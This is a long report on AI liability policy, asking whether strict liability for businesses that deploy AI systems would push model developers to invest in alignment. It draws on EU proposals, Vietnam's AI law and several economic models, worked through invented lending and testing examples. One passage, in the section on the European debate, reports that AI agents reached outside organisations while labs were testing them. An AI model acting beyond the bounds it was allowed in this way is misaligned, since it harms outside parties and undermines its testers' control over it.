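# Strict liability for operators of AI systems and developers' incentives to invest in alignment

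## Who pays when an automated decision does harm

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless. It has long applied to people who keep wild animals or store explosives. In recent years lawmakers have considered a version for artificial intelligence, under which a business that uses an AI system would pay for any harm the system's decisions cause. The main purpose is to compensate victims. Some supporters also expect businesses that have to pay for every mistake to look for models that make fewer, which would lead the companies that train models to spend more on alignment, the work of making a model do what it should. Whether this would happen is disputed.

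Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on small loans, and no employee looks at the refusals. The model treats irregular income as a sign of trouble and turns down a self-employed electrician who has never missed a payment. As a result, she loses a €5,000 deposit on a workshop. She bears that loss unless she has a legal claim against someone. The bank is the *operator*, the business or public body that puts an AI system to use and acts on its decisions (called the "deployer" in many statutes). The company that trained the model is the *developer*, or "lab" if it trains frontier models, the most capable ones. A separate software firm may have built the loan product on top of the model.

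What she can claim depends on the liability rule. Under *negligence*, she has to show that the bank failed to take reasonable care. She would probably fail, because the bank tested the system and its competitors use the same one. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, so her claim would be against the developer, and she would have to show a defect in a model she has never seen. Under *strict operator liability*, the bank pays without proof of fault. She still has to establish that the refusal was wrong and that it cost her the deposit, which is not easy for a loan that nobody was obliged to give her.

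If the bank pays the €5,000, it can absorb the loss, charge borrowers more, stop using the model, or try to recover the money from the lab. A legal right to recover it from another responsible party is called *recourse*, and a contractual promise to cover such losses is an *indemnity*. *Pass-through* means the movement of liability costs from operator to developer, whether through prices, contracts or the operator switching suppliers. Without pass-through, the electrician is compensated, but the lab has no added financial reason to change what it does.

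### Care and activity

Liability can change how carefully people do a risky thing (the care level) and how much of it they do (the activity level). To illustrate the difference, suppose the bank's model decides 100,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 200 of them, costing each of those applicants €5,000, or €1 million in total. A better-tested version would halve the errors but cost the bank an extra €300,000 a year.

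Under strict liability the bank buys the better version, because doing so saves it €500,000 in damages. It may also do so under negligence, since a court with all the facts would consider the bank careless if it didn't. But the court has to know that the better version exists and roughly what it would achieve, which is hard to know when the technology is this new.

The rules differ more clearly over the 100 wrong refusals that remain. A careful bank owes nothing for them under negligence, but under strict liability it owes another €500,000, or €5 per application, so it will automate only decisions where automation saves more than that. However, if strict liability covers only automated decisions, the bank owes nothing for the same mistake by a loan officer unless the officer was careless, so it may hand work back to people who make more errors than the model did.

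For the lab, care includes safety training, testing and interpretability (methods for finding out what happens inside a model and why it gives an output). Less activity means conservative deployment, which is releasing a model later, to fewer users, or with fewer powers than it could have. This report counts both as *alignment investment*, including the sales a lab gives up by waiting. A disclaimer in the bank's terms does not count. An extra clerk at the bank may prevent a good deal of harm but does not count either, because the model stays the same.

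In the example, the lab never receives the €1 million bill. It has a reason to produce the better version because the bank would now pay up to €500,000 a year extra for it, while a bank with no liability might pay nothing extra. The effect of the bank's liability on alignment depends on how much of that extra money the lab can capture and what it does to earn it.

### The European attempts

The most detailed plan for strict operator liability is the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a full draft regulation attached. In the resolution, liability is meant to compensate victims and to give people an economic reason to avoid causing harm or to "price into their behaviour" the risk of paying for it. The Parliament chose to hold operators liable because they control a risk, much as car owners do, and are often the first party a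 victim can identify.

Its definition of operator was wider than the everyday one. A "frontend" operator, such as the bank, is one that has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system's operation. A "backend" operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. A lab that hosts its model and keeps updating it fits this description fairly well. If there were several operators, each would be liable to the victim for the full sum, and they would then divide the cost among themselves according to how much control each had.

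The draft could have made developers directly liable, but it excluded any backend operator that the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive already covered. In 2020 it was unclear whether software was a product under that directive, and the European Parliament wanted to revise it to treat developers and backend operators as producers. That revision would have moved most labs from the draft's strict liability rule to the directive, under which the victim has to show a defect.

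The draft also applied strict liability only to "high-risk" systems on an official list. Its preamble mentions biased credit decisions among the harms AI can do, but its definition of high risk required harm that falls on people at random, and the drafters were thinking more of people in a public square than of customers who had agreed to deal with the system. A loan applicant seems closer to a customer. Unless the Commission had put credit systems on the list, the bank would have faced a presumption of fault, which it could have rebutted by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. Choosing a certified system would have created a presumption of due care in the selection. A bank would therefore have had a reason to buy a certified model, but little reason to pay extra for one that is better than the certificate requires.

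Even for listed systems, operators' liability would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for immaterial harm with a verifiable economic loss. Each cap applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same "operation" of a system. If a court had treated one faulty model update as a single operation, a thousand borrowers refused loans because of it would have shared at most €1 million. Operators would have had to carry insurance up to these amounts.

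The text contains surprisingly little on how costs move upstream from the operator. An operator that had paid the victim in full could seek redress from the producer of a defective system under product liability law. Any agreement that limited the victim's rights was void. But the European Parliament only asked the Commission to evaluate whether legislation was needed for clauses between businesses, such as one excluding the lab's liability to the bank.

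The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not take up the plan. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept liability based on fault but tried to make fault and causation easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela emphasized a different reason when he defended the withdrawal in Parliament on 22 October 2026, blaming "big reluctance" among national governments and saying that no agreement had been in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

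That debate split the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Síkela also pointed to the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026. In an interview shortly beforehand, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had objected that fines under the act punish companies without compensating anyone. The split did not entirely follow party lines. Soares notes that the German conservative Axel Voss wanted liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime.

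Since 2020, the focus of proposed liability had shifted from operators towards developers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable", and Stanciuc reports that she wants an act that covers testing and development. One reason for the shift is that the renewed calls, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), arose from AI agents that reached outside organisations while labs were testing them. During a test, the lab is both developer and operator, with no separate company such as a bank deploying the system, so the old argument for starting with the operator is weaker.

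### The United States, and one country that has tried it

American law has no general AI liability statute, and the default is negligence. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts can impose strict liability on "abnormally dangerous" activities, based on factors such as the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Building frontier models could conceivably qualify. But courts are slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's control. American product liability mixes strict and negligence-like rules and varies by state, and most courts that have considered the matter have not treated standalone software as a product.

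In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo similarly says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He adds that negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. Operators are already being sued too, including health insurers whose patients allege that AI systems wrongly denied care their doctors had recommended. The electrician would have a harder time than someone with a physical injury, because the general duty of care in American tort law protects people's bodies and property. The duties for other kinds of loss are "more limited", according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

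No country appears to impose strict liability on the operators of AI systems in general. Vietnam comes closest with its *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 29, published in English by Viet Nam News, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate victims for damage the system causes, even if everyone ran it according to the rules. The exceptions are when the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or when the cause was force majeure or an emergency. After paying, the deployer can seek reimbursement from the developer or provider "if there is an agreement between the parties".

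The invented bank would fall under this rule. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reports that the official list has 46 systems, and one of the two banking entries is AI that makes credit decisions independently. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes that many of the listed systems count as high-risk only where the AI's output is the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review. A bank might therefore avoid the high-risk classification by having an employee review the AI's output.

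The Vietnamese rule is mild for developers. According to VietNamNet, an earlier draft would have made both providers and deployers pay without fault, but the final text names only the deployer. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, concludes that developers are not automatically liable and that much now depends on contracts, indemnities and insurance. The law encourages liability insurance but does not require it. This makes Vietnam close to a pure test of whether bargaining alone will pass deployers' liability costs back to developers, but it is too early for results. The list of systems came into force only in August 2026, and banks with systems already running have until September 2027 to comply. Nong complains in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* that the law gives only a general framework and does not resolve the hard cases about highly autonomous systems.

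Other new laws do not go as far. Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, leaves victims' claims to the ordinary rules of the Civil Code. In *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) expect those rules to require proof of fault before a system's owner is liable. Brazil's AI bill was still waiting for a vote in August 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

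There is no record yet of how AI labs respond when a country makes operators strictly liable for all the harm their systems cause. The evidence has to come from arrangements that partly resemble this rule, such as product liability in other industries, data-protection rules on automated decisions, and the contracts and insurance policies that already divide up AI losses.

Some people expect strict operator liability to make models safer. Drawing on Andrea Bertolini's study for the European Parliament, they think operators will pass the cost of liability on to developers through prices and contracts until developers find alignment worth paying for. Their nearest critics share the aim but would make the developer liable, because only the developer can change the model. A bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, takes this approach. A third group doubts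 that lawsuits against anyone can be the main way to make models safer, because they come late, cannot recover more than a defendant owns and may encourage companies to keep quiet. Van der Merwe and colleagues hold a moderate form of this view and would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

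## The case that operators will make developers pay for safety

Supporters of strict operator liability start with what is easiest for the victim and turn to the developer later. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, gives the fullest recent version of the proposal. Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with one obvious party for the victim to sue. That party is whoever controls the system, profits from using it and was the last to deal with the victim.

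The electrician who lost her deposit would claim against her bank, without having to find out whether the mistake began with the lab, the software firm or the bank's own settings. The bank's only defence would be force majeure or, in a variant that Bertolini leaves open, her own recklessness. Bertolini would also drop the liability caps in the Parliament's 2020 draft, because €2 million is a lot for an accident with a smart-home device but far too little for a driverless-car crash involving several parties.

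Bertolini argues that the draft's rule, under which each of several operators owes the full sum, does not address the hardest problem: nobody knows what happened. In a common legal example, two hunters fire at the same moment, one bullet hits a third hunter, and nobody can tell whose it was. Making both pay seems fair. According to Bertolini, an AI accident is more like a death in the forest that could have come from a gunshot, a wolf or a falling branch, and some of the suspects may have had nothing to do with it. If all the operators were liable anyway, each would insure against the whole loss, and together they would pay for much more insurance than the risk requires.

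Bertolini prefers to name two liable parties rather than a single operator, to match the terms of the AI Act. The provider sells a system under its own name, and the deployer uses one in its business. Each would be liable to the victims it dealt with. A lab would therefore be directly liable to people who use its chatbot, but the bank would still have to pay the electrician, because she dealt with the bank.

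### How the bill is supposed to travel

Once an operator has compensated a victim, it can try to pass the cost on to the developer. Few borrowers would sue a developer over €5,000, but a bank that has paid 200 such claims because of the same malfunction can combine them in one lawsuit, and Bertolini expects it to have the money and technical knowledge that individual victims lack. The bank could also act without going to court, by bringing up the payments in its next contract negotiation, asking for a lower price, or moving to a competitor with a better model.

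Bertolini also expects operators to insure themselves and add the premium to their prices. Safer systems would then be cheaper to use, and "markets will ideally favour their selection". But the premium puts pressure on the lab only if the insurer charges less for a safer model, because then the bank has a reason to look for one. Otherwise, the bank just passes the premium on to borrowers in the price of its loans.

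Bertolini's study bases its case for strict liability on compensation, with safer AI as a hoped-for side effect. Bertolini argues that product liability has had no measurable effect on how much companies spend on safety, attributes that spending to reputation and safety regulation, and cites economic theory in which fault-based rules deter better than strict ones. People who expect strict operator liability to improve alignment therefore give the side effect much more weight than Bertolini does.

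Proponents can reply that product liability may be a poor test because it so rarely costs companies anything in Europe, where Bertolini reports only 798 court cases in 25 countries between 2000 and 2016. Under a rule that let nearly every victim collect, an operator would receive regular bills that it could show to its supplier. Economists have long studied whether suppliers of other products spend more on safety in this situation.

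### When it is enough for the buyer to be liable

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) asked who should pay when the buyer of a dangerous product, such as a gun or a lawnmower, injures someone else. In the AI case, the operator is the buyer, the model is the product and the electrician is the person injured.

In their model the manufacturer spends x on the safety of each unit, and the buyer spends y on precautions. The probability of an accident, π(x, y), falls as either of them spends more. An accident does damage d, of which the law makes the buyer pay δc and the manufacturer δm. Manufacturers compete so hard that the price only covers their costs, including the damages they expect to pay. The full cost of a unit to the buyer is therefore:

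x + y + π(x, y) × (δc + δm)

A manufacturer that does not offer the level of safety that minimizes this sum will lose the customer to one that does. The design of the product therefore depends on the total, δc + δm. If the total equals d, the manufacturer has to weigh the whole harm, even if it pays none of it directly. The split mainly affects the buyer, who considers only δc when deciding how careful to be.

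Hay and Spier prove that when buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, holding only them liable gives the best possible result: buyers use the product carefully, demand the right safety features, and buy the right amount. This is the clearest argument for strict operator liability. The lab does not need to be liable, because its customers demand the safety features a court would have required.

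The result fails if the buyer is *judgment-proof*, meaning that its assets and insurance can't cover the harm it causes. If the buyer has only w to pay damage of d, it behaves as if the damage were w. It takes too little care, the manufacturer designs for a customer who ignores part of the harm, and the market sells too many units. Hay and Spier's remedy is *residual liability*, under which the buyer pays what it can and the manufacturer pays the rest, d − w. They prove that no other strict liability rule does better, although buyers still take too little care. The buyer pays first because it can see how safe the product is before buying it, while the manufacturer can't see how the buyer will use it.

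Residual liability can drive away harmless customers when the seller cannot tell them from dangerous ones. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. 99% of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer owes the damages, it has to add $3 per unit, which raises the price to $13, a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. Once they leave, only the dangerous buyers remain, and the price rises to $310. By Hay and Spier's measure of total welfare, it would be better if the manufacturer had no liability, although the people injured by the product would then get nothing. A lab that has to cover the harm done by its riskiest customers could similarly drive away many small, careful ones.

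Differences in buyers' wealth cause another problem. The manufacturer has to charge insolvent buyers more because it will have to pay their damages, so insolvent buyers pretend to be solvent. To deter them, manufacturers end up selling solvent buyers a version that is safer and more expensive than it should be. Hay and Spier count the extra spending as waste, though someone worried about alignment may not object much to it. They conclude that buyer-only liability is better if most buyers are solvent. The problem disappears if the manufacturer can tell which buyers are solvent and charge accordingly. A lab could partly do this by asking business customers for proof of insurance.

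### A hundred operators and one round of testing

A hypothetical example helps show where pass-through can fail. A developer supplies its model to 100 operators, each with a 2% chance every year of a $1 million loss for which it is strictly liable. Extra testing would cut that chance to 1% and cost the developer $600,000 a year.

The testing saves each operator an average of $10,000 a year, or $1 million in total. If the developer can raise its fees by the whole saving, it nets $400,000 and does the testing. As with the bank, the operators are willing to pay only because of the liability rule.

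Now suppose the operators bargain well and keep half of the saving. The developer would collect $500,000, less than the cost of testing, so it doesn't test. The operators would be better off as a group if they paid it another $100,000, but each would rather have the others pay.

The developer also skips the testing if the operators are poor. If each operator can pay only $0.5 million, testing saves each one $5,000 a year, so all 100 together will pay at most $500,000 for it. The victims bear the rest of the harm and have no say in the price. Under residual liability, the developer owes the other $0.5 million for each loss, so its expected liability is $1 million a year without testing and $500,000 with it. The developer saves $500,000 by testing and can charge the operators for the $500,000 they save, so the testing is again worth $1 million to the developer.

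If the operators are poor and also bargain well, whether the developer tests depends on when the parties set the fee. If they agree before testing on a fee for the operators' half of the saving, the developer gets $250,000 from the operators, keeps its own $500,000 and tests. But if they negotiate after the testing, the operators know that the developer's costs have fallen and can ask for half of that saving too. The developer's total gain is then back to $500,000, and it would have done better not to test.

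Finally, the investment can be lost because operators don't see it, in which case they will pay the same fee for a tested model as for an untested one. They can't learn much from experience either, because an operator would have on average one loss in 50 years without the testing and one in 100 years with it. Even if all 100 operators shared their records, and their losses were independent, they would see one loss or none in about 40% of years with an untested model.

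Competition between developers helps with the bargaining problem. A developer that tests needs only $6,000 more from each of its 100 customers to cover the cost, and each customer saves $10,000, so a rival that doesn't test will lose business. Competition produces safety in this way in Hay and Spier's model. However, they assume that safety costs a fixed amount per unit sold, as a gun lock does, while a round of testing costs $600,000 whether an AI model has ten customers or a thousand. If half of the operators were tied to each of two developers, each developer would need $12,000 per customer for testing worth $10,000 to that customer, and neither would test. A developer in this example needs at least 60 customers to recover the cost of testing.

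### A model of the AI market

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) studies a market more like the one for language models, with a single developer and several competing operators. Only the operators bear the costs of accidents, as they would under strict operator liability, although Tsoy's accident costs also include lost reputation. The example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

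The developer moves first and decides how much to invest in safety. Each operator then negotiates a fee with it, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes with the other operators for customers. The operator's cost for each unit it sells is:

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's investment in safety, which Tsoy measures in training examples, and k is the operator's investment. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well the developer's general training carries over to the operator's task. The *safety penalty* b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β sets how quickly training prevents them. The term a covers all other costs, including those of accidents that training can't prevent. A heavier liability rule raises b and may also raise a.

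The operator wants the total level of safety, k + n^ρ, at which one more unit of training costs as much as it saves. If λ is the price of a unit of training for the operator, and A is the amount of profit it loses when its costs rise, this target level is:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, the target is the square root of bA/λ, so doubling the safety penalty raises the target by about 41%. To double the target, a legislature would have to quadruple the penalty. The operator counts what the developer has already done toward the target and adds only the difference, or nothing if the developer has exceeded it.

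The analysis so far supports operator liability. Competition between operators even pushes the target above the level that would maximize the industry's profit, because an operator with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals.

The developer's side is less encouraging. Its investment is the lesser of two amounts, n_b and n_s (or the baseline level of an untrained model, if that is higher). The first, n_b, rises with the safety penalty. The second does not depend on the penalty at all. When operators pay a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model, it is:

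n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

In this formula, m is the number of operators, λ_p is the developer's cost per unit of safety training, and φ is the developer's bargaining power, meaning its share of the gain from each deal.

Heavier operator liability does not increase developers' incentive to invest in safety when operators top up safety themselves. If an operator will reach its safety target anyway, extra work by the developer prevents no accidents at that operator. It only saves the operator some training, and the value of that saving depends on the price of training, however expensive accidents are.

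The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an example with ten operators, equal bargaining power (φ = ½), equal training costs, β = 1 and ρ = ½. The units are arbitrary.

| Safety penalty (bA/λ) | Developer's investment (n) | What it contributes to safety (√n) | Each operator's own addition (k) | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 64 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8 |

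The first fourfold increase in the penalty makes the developer invest about a third more, which brings its investment to the ceiling, n_s. The next fourfold increase has no effect on that investment. Victims still benefit, since total safety doubles from 4 to 8, but the operators do all of the additional work, which this report does not count as alignment investment by the lab.

At the highest penalty in the table, the industry as a whole would earn the most if the developer invested 25, four times what it actually invests. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. The operators would be willing to pay for the extra work together, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has spent the money, and keeps part of the benefit. The same problem arose in the invented example, where the operators kept half of the saving from testing.

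The supporters' best answer is probably that operators cannot improve every kind of safety themselves. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can do little about flaws that only someone with full access to the model could find. For these flaws, λ is in effect enormous, so the ceiling n_s no longer limits the developer's investment, which instead follows n_b and rises with the penalty. Tsoy shows that the model also works with several safety properties at once, each with its own penalty and training costs. Operator liability could thus leave the lab's work on one problem unchanged and increase its work on another. How much of alignment consists of problems that operators can do little about is an empirical question, and Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, not catastrophic risks.

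### Does it matter whom the victim sues?

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable too, assuming that operators pay by the token and that the two sides bargain over both the fee and the operator's safety training. The result depends on whether the law creates new liability or redistributes existing liability.

If making the developer liable adds new liability, the total penalty for accidents grows, which encourages investment in safety. But some accidents will happen regardless of training, and paying for them makes the business less profitable, so the parties sell less and have less reason to invest. Investment rises overall if training can prevent most of the harm. Even then, the most the developer will invest on its own stays the same. If operators are already paying for safety beyond that level, they also pay for the extra safety, even though the new liability falls on the developer.

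If the law only moves part of the operators' existing liability to the developer, the fees rise but investment and profits stay the same. The developer charges more to cover its new costs, and the operators can afford it because they bear less liability. Hay and Spier's formula works in much the same way, because the manufacturer's design depends on the sum of the two liabilities.

This is a strong point for Bertolini's plan. If the choice of defendant makes no difference to safety, the law can choose the one victims can find most easily, usually the operator. But the point shows only that operator liability need not be worse for alignment than developer liability. It assumes that everyone can pay, that operators know how much the developer has invested, and that fees adjust freely.

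Other policies in Tsoy's model affect the developer when operator liability doesn't. A legal minimum on the developer's investment raises that investment directly, though the developer may leave the market if the minimum is too high. A subsidy for the developer's safety training lowers λ_p and so raises the ceiling.

### What operators and developers would have to be like

The argument depends on operators being able to pay damages. Bertolini has in mind businesses with insurance, and a large bank fits this description. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that operators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the model to the setting where it does harm. Even a rich operator can behave like a poor one, because, as Hay and Spier mention, a low chance of being held responsible has about the same effect as being unable to pay.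 In the invented example, the developer would lose the same $500,000 if only half of the victims managed to claim. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula where each operator bears some fraction of the harm it causes. Operators spend too little on checking their systems whenever that fraction is below one, and it falls toward zero when enforcement is weak or when harm is diffuse and slow to appear.

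Operators can reward developers for safety only if they can tell how safe a system is. Hay and Spier assume that buyers see this perfectly, and in Tsoy's model operators know how much the developer has invested before they agree on a fee. Real operators know much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), full information about how developers manage risks is not public, which makes it hard to trace a harm back to a particular design choice. An operator that cannot trace the harm will also struggle to win a recourse claim. Published test results, audits or an insurer with data from many operators could provide some of the missing information, and a supporter of operator liability would expect demand for all of them to grow once operators had to pay for harms.

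For operators' liability to improve safety, developers need some bargaining power, but not too much. In Tsoy's model, a developer invests more when it can keep more of the gain, so a developer with little bargaining power is bad for safety. A developer with too much power could impose terms that leave operators with the liability. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* predicts that American and Chinese developers will use waivers to shift the risk to their customers, and that a start-up that adapts a model may have to accept all the liability for what the model does. In theory, operators could still make developers invest in safety under these terms. A waiver prevents an operator from recovering damages from the developer, but an operator that bears all the liability has even more reason to pay for a safer model, provided that one is available.

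Operators' ability to choose among suppliers is therefore important, although the two models disagree about how much. In Hay and Spier's model, suppliers invest in safety almost entirely because they compete for customers. Tsoy finds that additional developers would lower fees without changing investment in safety, but this finding depends on switching being costly for operators. Without switching costs, Tsoy's developers would compete their profits down to zero and leave the market. A tested model is worth $10,000 a year to the operators in the invented example, but an operator that has built its software and trained its staff around its present supplier may well spend more than that on moving to another.

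## The case for making the developer liable instead

Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see what they are paying for, as does Tsoy. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) find that a developer whose investment nobody else can see invests nothing if only the operator is liable.

### A doctor, an AI and a secret investment

The operator in their model is an expert who chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as a doctor choosing between an established drug and surgery. The drug brings her no gain and does no harm. Surgery brings her a gain of V, but with probability q the patient is unsuitable for it. In that case, the patient suffers harm H and the doctor loses d, mainly in reputation.

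Before deciding, the doctor can buy advice from an AI. The AI's *accuracy* is the probability that its advice rests on sound information, in which case the advice is right. Otherwise the AI is hallucinating and its advice is right half the time, so an AI with an accuracy of 0.5 is right three times out of four. The doctor can pay to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer starts from a baseline accuracy that everyone knows and can secretly pay to raise it.

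In the paper's numerical example, V and d are both 4, H is 20 and q is 0.3. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

Suppose first that the doctor has to pay the damages. She then bears the whole harm and weighs it as society would. With these numbers, she ignores the AI if its accuracy is below about 0.14. Between 0.14 and 0.89 she checks any advice to operate, and above 0.89 she follows it without checking. De Chiara and colleagues prove that her choices are efficient, given the AI she has.

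The developer has no reason to give the operator a better AI. She pays what she believes the AI is worth, and spending she can't see doesn't change her belief, so the developer always keeps more money by spending nothing on improving it. She can work this out, so she expects baseline accuracy and pays for that. She wouldn't take a high price as evidence of a better AI, because a developer that had spent nothing could charge the same price.

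If the developer has to pay the damages, it gains from every error it prevents. When the doctor does not check, the developer raises accuracy until

marginal cost of accuracy = qH/2

A hallucinating AI recommends surgery only half the time, which halves the harm. The developer still invests less than it should, since it ignores what better advice is worth to the doctor. The doctor now risks only her reputation, which in this example is not enough to make her check anything.

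The table applies the paper's formulas to its example. "Value" is the joint profit of the doctor and the developer after damages, which equals total welfare if the damages fully compensate patients.

| Baseline accuracy | Value if the doctor is liable | Chance of harm if the doctor is liable | Accuracy if the developer is liable | Value if the developer is liable | Chance of harm if the developer is liable |
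|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 2.1% | 0.48 | 0.23 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.5% | 0.63 | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.74 | 0.9% | 0.80 | 1.78 | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 1.5% | 0.98 | 2.60 | 0.3% |

When the AI is poor, making the doctor liable is better, because her checks prevent more harm than the developer's work would. Above a baseline of about 0.65, developer liability ranks higher by value. Once the AI is so accurate that the doctor wouldn't check it even if she were liable, making her liable achieves very little, while making the developer liable still improves the model. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology matures.

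The ranking by harm reverses at a much higher baseline than the ranking by value. At a baseline of 0.7, developer liability has the higher value even though patients are harmed about three times as often. The doctor's checks cost money and sometimes lead her to discard correct advice, and both count as losses in the model. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm would keep the doctor liable until the baseline reaches about 0.89, where she stops checking.

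### Checking can replace accuracy

A doctor with more reputation at stake may check the AI even if the developer pays the damages. The developer then owes nothing for the errors she catches, so its marginal benefit from accuracy falls from qH/2 to (1 − m)qH/2. With the example's values for the harm and the check, it falls from 3 to 0.6.

Better checking can therefore make the model worse. If m rises, the developer may stop building an accurate model that nobody needs to check and build a cheaper one that the doctor has to check. This division of labour may be sensible, but De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can fall too far, because the developer doesn't count its value to the doctor. This is a problem for anyone who wants both close human oversight and more alignment investment, since each reduces the need for the other.

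### How much depends on secrecy

De Chiara and colleagues show in an extension of their model that if operators could observe accuracy, operator liability would produce the right amount of checking and investment. That matches Hay and Spier's result. But if accuracy is hidden, moving liability to the developer changes how much the developer invests, whereas in Tsoy's model the move changes only the fees.

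In practice, operators have partial information about a model. They can test it on their own cases and read published results, but they can't inspect its training data or see how it will behave in rare situations. The finding that the developer invests nothing is also extreme, because the developer in the theoretical model makes a single sale and has no reputation to protect, while a real lab wants its customers to renew. Reputation probably protects operators better against frequent errors, which they notice, than against rare and expensive ones.

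A developer could also volunteer to be liable. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's 2023 pledge to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output may work this way. The pledge gives Microsoft a reason to prevent infringement, and customers who know this may be willing to pay more.

### When rules for operators make developers do less

Pressure on operators can reduce a developer's safety work even if neither hides information from the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. The developer sets an initial level of safety, the specialist adds to it, and they share revenue that rises with the final level. Each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

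If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49. The developer can then stop its safety work altogether, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 alone and still makes a very small profit by doing so. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the product's safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

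When Laufer and colleagues let the two sides renegotiate the revenue split, the developer ends up with about 88% and safety again falls to 0.49. They prove that such a weak rule exists for every split unless one side takes all the revenue. Regulating both sides works much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

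Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Without regulation, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts back loses revenue. A minimum protects the developer from this loss because the specialist has to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's operators make up the shortfall even without regulation, since they raise safety to their own target. A minimum below that target changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's investment.

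Both results concern safety minimums, whereas strict liability puts a price on every accident, as in Tsoy's model, however careful the operator was. A negligence rule is closer to a minimum, because an operator that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. So the backfiring result is a better argument against a lenient negligence rule for operators than against strict operator liability.

### Treating frontier AI like dynamite

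De Chiara and colleagues model errors that a careful expert might catch. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worries more about harm that no operator could prevent or pay for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he proposes that courts treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, and hold developers strictly liable for its dangers.

Weil objects to negligence because courts applying it ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a lab used the usual alignment techniques but not whether it should have released the model at all. A lab that used every standard technique could then owe nothing, even if it knew those techniques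 were inadequate. Strict liability would give the lab a financial reason to wait for better ones.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds that customers can leave an unsafe supplier but strangers can't. This is a reason to make someone liable, but not necessarily the developer, since an operator that had to compensate strangers would also have a reason to protect them. The argument for choosing the developer is that AI companies know best which precautions would work. Weil's examples, almost none of which an operator could carry out, include changes to a system's architecture, alignment and interpretability research, and testing before a lab uses a new model internally.

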